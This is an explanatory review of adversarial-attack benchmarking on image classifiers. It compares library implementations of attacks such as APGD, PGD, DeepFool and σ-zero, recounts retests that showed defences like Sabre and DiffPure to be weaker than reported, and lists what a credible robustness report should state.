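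The choice of loss can matter. DLR takes the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 6 and 4, the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67, and the attack tries to push it below zero. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but raises the probability of the correct label from about 98% to almost exactly 100%. The gradient of cross-entropy then shrinks to nearly zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero.

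But the original also uses cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and under ℓ∞ it scored 99.0% on the undefended model, slightly more than AdvLib's 97.9%. On Wang and colleagues' model, the two were within 0.3 percentage points. If the loss is the cause, something about the ImageNet models or images must make cross-entropy fail there. The original code, or the way AttackBench calls it, may also have a separate problem with ImageNet. Running AdvLib's version with cross-entropy on the same images would help decide between these explanations, because a score still near 97% would rule out the loss as the cause.

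The published figures also conflict. In their table of the best attacks, Cinà and colleagues group implementations that "yield similar results", and for ℓ2 on ImageNet they list the original APGD with AdvLib's at 95.9%. That can't be right if the original scored 36.2%. The paper doesn't give scores for individual ImageNet models, so readers can't tell whether the original did poorly on all four or failed badly on some. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is weak evidence about either the loss or the original code.

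### When every library gets the same poor result

DeepFool does badly in every library tested when the model is k-winners-take-all, the CIFAR-10 defence that causes gradient masking. Under ℓ2, the original scored 1.2%, Foolbox's version 0.9% and ART's 0.8%. Only Foolbox's version was tested under ℓ∞, where it also scored 0.9%. These versions fooled the model on 92% to 100% of images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary.

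DeepFool's algorithm explains this well. It relies on a linear approximation of the network, but k-winners-take-all makes the output jump as different values win, so the local slope is a poor guide to the boundary between two labels. More passes wouldn't help much, because DeepFool stops once the model mislabels the image. The original implementation used only 4 forward and 20 backward passes on average. FAB relies on a similar approximation, and both its original implementation and AdvLib's version scored below 2% on this model under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

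An attack can have both a weak algorithm and a poor implementation. On the undefended model, the original DeepFool and Foolbox's version both scored 67.2% under ℓ2, but ART's scored 47.9%. ART's version used all 2,000 passes and still succeeded on only 78.1% of images. The algorithm explains DeepFool's failure on k-winners-take-all, but something in ART's code or settings must explain its lower score on the undefended model.

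The fast gradient sign method is a useful control because its single step leaves a programmer little to choose or get wrong. Under ℓ∞, all five libraries that offer it score identically on each CIFAR-10 model, from 51.8% on k-winners-take-all to 84.1% on the certified defence. Under ℓ2, the versions differ by at most 1.2 percentage points on the undefended model. This suggests that AttackBench treats the libraries alike, and that the large gaps between versions of other attacks come from the programs or their settings.

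Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the strongest algorithms share. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. These attacks differ in many other ways too, so the pattern doesn't prove that either feature causes the high scores.

Good results for one attack are also weak evidence about the rest of a library. AdvLib supplies many of the top-ranked implementations, but on Wang and colleagues' model its ℓ2 version of PGD scored 29.4%, against 94.9% for TorchAttacks', 93.3% for ART's and 86.4% for Foolbox's. AdvLib's version succeeded on every image and used almost all its passes, so neither the unlimited-budget check nor the pass count would have revealed a problem. The algorithm can't be at fault, because the other three libraries do much better with it. AdvLib's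 ℓ∞ version of PGD scored 95.9% on the same model, so its PGD isn't poor in general.

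## What the results mean for claims of robustness

Anyone choosing an attack for a robustness test needs to know which ones come close to the smallest known perturbations. Cinà and colleagues rank them by global optimality, the average of an attack's scores over the tested models. These are the top two for each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
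| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD-ℓ1 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | Targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD, DDN and FMN are minimum-norm attacks. Targeted APGD runs APGD against several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. No attack reached 100%, so Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several.

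AttackBench also advises testing new defences with "different attacks than those normally used in the literature". Its own table gives little support for this in the ℓ∞ case, because the top-ranked attacks are already part of AutoAttack, the usual ℓ∞ test. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB and the gradient-free attack Square, and RobustBench runs it on the models submitted to it.

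### Which claims are most exposed

The choice of attack matters much more for some norms than for others. On the adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues, targeted APGD scored 99.8% under ℓ∞, and plain PGD scored between 94.6% and 97.9% in all five libraries that offer it. Under ℓ0, σ-zero scored 99.8% on the same model, but the next best attack scored only 78.4%. PDPGD, which does well under the other norms, scored 44.2%.

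Sparse attacks are harder to design because the number of changed values has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. A change of size d counts as d² / (d² + 0.001), so a change of 0.5 counts as almost 1 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. Gradient steps can then shrink the small changes. After each step, the attack deletes every change below a threshold, which it raises while the model is mislabelling the image and lowers otherwise. Cinà and colleagues argue that earlier ℓ0 attacks were either slow or inaccurate, and that the inaccurate ones made models look more robust than they were. AttackBench's results support this, so claims of robustness to sparse changes that predate σ-zero are worth retesting.

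Results that rest on one library attack at its default settings may also overstate robustness. On Wang and colleagues' model under ℓ∞, ART's APGD did little better than the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which scored 60.3%. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and calls it the most widely used method, while acknowledging that stronger attacks exist.

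Faulty attack code casts the least doubt on robustness claims about adversarially trained models that AutoAttack has tested under ℓ∞. Some doubt remains on ImageNet, because the inventors of APGD also created AutoAttack, and their original APGD code performed unexpectedly poorly on that dataset.

### From weak code to an inflated result

The argument that weak code has inflated published results has four premises:

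1. Weak implementations of attacks are in circulation.
2. Researchers used one of them to test a published defence.
3. At the perturbation budget they reported, it missed adversarial examples that better code would have found.
4. None of their other attacks broke those images either.

If all four conditions hold, the published robust accuracy is too high. AttackBench shows only that weak attack code is in circulation. Cinà and colleagues didn't trace which defence papers had used it.

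Nor does a low optimality score show how many adversarial examples an attack missed at a particular ε. Suppose a model labels four unmodified images correctly, and two attacks find perturbations of these sizes, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Best known | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Both attacks have an average of 10.5, against 9.5 for the best known, which gives each a local optimality of (16 − 10.5) / (16 − 9.5) = 0.85. At ε = 8/255, attack A breaks two images and gives a robust accuracy of 50%, the same as the best known result. Attack B breaks only one and gives 75%. Two attacks with the same local optimality can therefore differ by 25 percentage points in their error on robust accuracy, even when one of them has no error.

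### Cases in which bad tests inflated the results

The missing premises have to come from retests of particular defences. An early case is DeepSec, a platform on which Ling and colleagues tested 13 defended models with 16 attacks in 2019. They had rewritten many of the attacks and defences to fit a common interface. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each.

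On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for its FGSM attack at ε = 0.3. Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Over 16 runs, DeepSec's code averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average, and chance can't explain the gap. For JSMA, DeepSec reported 76%, while the CleverHans code reached 95%.

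DeepSec shows that faulty rewritten attacks have been used in a published comparison of defences. It doesn't show how much they inflated the defences' results, because Ling and colleagues created their adversarial examples on an undefended model and then replayed them against the defended ones. This larger problem would have made the defences look too strong even if the attack code had been perfect.

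Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, came closer to measuring the effect. They found the error that AttackBench's wrapper corrects, returning the last perturbation instead of the best, in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. They then retested seven defences on 100 images each, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST. The table gives the robust accuracy under the original test, under APGD with each of two losses, and after they had repaired the test:

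| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

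Coding errors account for only part of these drops. The test of ensemble diversity, for example, had simply stopped after 10 steps. For k-winners-take-all, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example on 23 of the 100 images. Correcting that error alone would have cut robust accuracy from 67% to 44%. The further drop to 9% came from running the attack longer and averaging its gradients over noisy copies of each image.

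Pintor and colleagues picked most of these defences because earlier work had already shown their tests to be wrong, so we can't use the table to estimate how common such errors are. With the better loss for each defence, APGD reduced robust accuracy to at most 3% on four of the seven, but left it between 12% and 51% on the other three. Neither loss was better on every defence, which is a good reason to run both.

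A more recent case involves Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters each input before classifying it. They reported that the best attacks succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to a single line of their evaluation code that replaced the filter's gradient with a crude estimate. Testers use this technique, called BPDA, when part of a model has no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one. When Carlini removed the replacement, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

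According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras accepted this result and then released three more versions of the code. One-line changes cut these versions' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, 0% and 4%. In their reply, Diallo and Patras say that they used BPDA to make sure the filter was differentiable, and that designing attacks specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. Carlini answers that any published defence will face such attacks.

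An earlier warning sign was the 92.66% accuracy that Diallo and Patras reported at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attack turn any image solid grey. They replied, correctly, that no attack is guaranteed to find such a perturbation, but this means their figure measured the failure of the attack rather than the strength of the defence.

Sabre's error was in the code around the model, not in an attack library. AttackBench couldn't have caught it, because even an attack with a perfect score would have received the wrong gradient.

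### Retests of newer defences

Better attack libraries have not ended the problem. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere" defence combines predictions from several layers of a network, which sees noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They started with standard attacks and then added known techniques one at a time:

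| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| + aimed at a copy of the model with a simpler voting rule | 32.6% |
| + gradients averaged over the model's randomness | 27.5% |
| + further steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

AutoAttack thus overstated robust accuracy by about 50 points, and no known fault in its code caused this. The defence's randomness and voting rule had masked the gradients, and an adaptive attack, one designed for this defence, was needed to get around the masking.

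The first version of the retest also had a bug. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's perturbation from the previous one's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than ε allowed. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the attack stays within ε, so faulty attack code can also make a model look weaker than it is.

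The defence DiffPure adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial change too. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with estimated gradients. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found this way of estimating gradients flawed, and argues that their replacements were inadequate too. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack designed for this kind of defence. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original 70.64%, because DiffBreak doesn't limit its changes by an ℓp norm.

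### Objections to the ranking

Cinà and colleagues have a stake in their own ranking beyond AdvLib, because members of the team also helped invent σ-zero, DDN and FMN. Their attacks come first under ℓ0 and ℓ2. However, the code is public, and outsiders' attacks lead under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ (PDPGD, by Matyasko and Chau, and APGD, by Croce and Hein). These results ease the concern that the ranking favours the team's own attacks. They do less to ease the same concern about AdvLib, which supplied the winning version of PDPGD.

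DDN's lead on CIFAR-10 is also small, and it ties with APGD at 92.9%. Foolbox's DDN and an AdvLib variant that Cinà and colleagues label DDN-NQ both reach that average over the five models, so DDN's place doesn't depend on the AdvLib variant. AdvLib's plain DDN averages 88.5%, which is below FMN.

The benchmark's rules may matter more than any bias in the code. AttackBench scores attacks by the smallest perturbations they find, which favors minimum-norm attacks, the kind that members of the team have mostly developed. APGD's high scores suggest that this disadvantage is small for a good fixed-budget attack. Outsiders could test this directly by rerunning the benchmark with all passes used at one common ε.

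Another objection is that default settings understate what an expert could achieve. This is fair if someone uses the score to judge the algorithm itself. The score is more useful as a guide to what happens when a tester calls a library function without tuning it, though it can be too generous, because the wrapper hides the error that Pintor and colleagues found in four libraries. The settings of the model under attack can matter too. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which covers attacks on networks that process graphs, found that choosing the attacked models realistically could shift the results by more than 15%.

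AttackBench's most serious limitation is that it has no adaptive attacks. AdvLib's APGD has the top ℓ∞ score on k-winners-take-all, 95.8%, but Pintor and colleagues adapted PGD to that defence and cut its robust accuracy to 9%, from 28% under APGD. They averaged the gradient across 2,000 noisy copies of an image, and computing even one such gradient would exceed AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes. A high score on a model that masks its gradients therefore means only that the other general-purpose attacks did no better.

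AttackBench also leaves out attacks that use no gradients, which Cinà and colleagues hope to add. Such a comparison is feasible, since in the σ-zero paper Cinà and colleagues compare their attack with Sparse-RS, which needs no backward passes, and give Sparse-RS twice as many steps to equalise the total number of passes.

### Robustness tests and the EU AI Act

In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues connect these problems to the EU AI Act, which sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. They argue that if a developer uses a weak attack to show that a system meets these requirements, the resulting assurance may be worthless. They warn against using off-the-shelf attack code without validating it, especially for safety-critical systems or regulatory purposes.

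The follow-up summarises the AttackBench results and adds no new experiments. The concern that faulty attack code could let a system pass a regulatory test is plausible but undocumented, as the follow-up names no such case. The concern doesn't apply to certified methods, whose guarantees don't depend on attacks.

### What a robustness report should state

Because a failed attack proves little by itself, readers need to know how hard the tester tried. A credible report should therefore give:

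- **The code:** the library, its version and any changes to it.
- **The settings:** the loss, step size, number of iterations and number of starts, including any left at their defaults.
- **The computation:** the forward and backward passes per image. A count close to zero would have exposed TorchAttacks' APGD, which did nothing.
- **The full curve:** robust accuracy at every ε from zero to the point where no image survives, and the result of the unlimited-budget check.
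- **Several attacks:** the results of each and of all of them combined image by image. At least one should use no gradients, and at least one should be designed for the defence.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of images and, if the model or attack is random, the spread over repeated runs. With 100 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is 5 percentage points.

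The tester should also publish the adversarial examples. After their own bug, Zhang and colleagues had the attack save its images to disk and used a separate script to test them against the original defence and data. Such a script can check that each change stays within ε and that the model mislabels the image.
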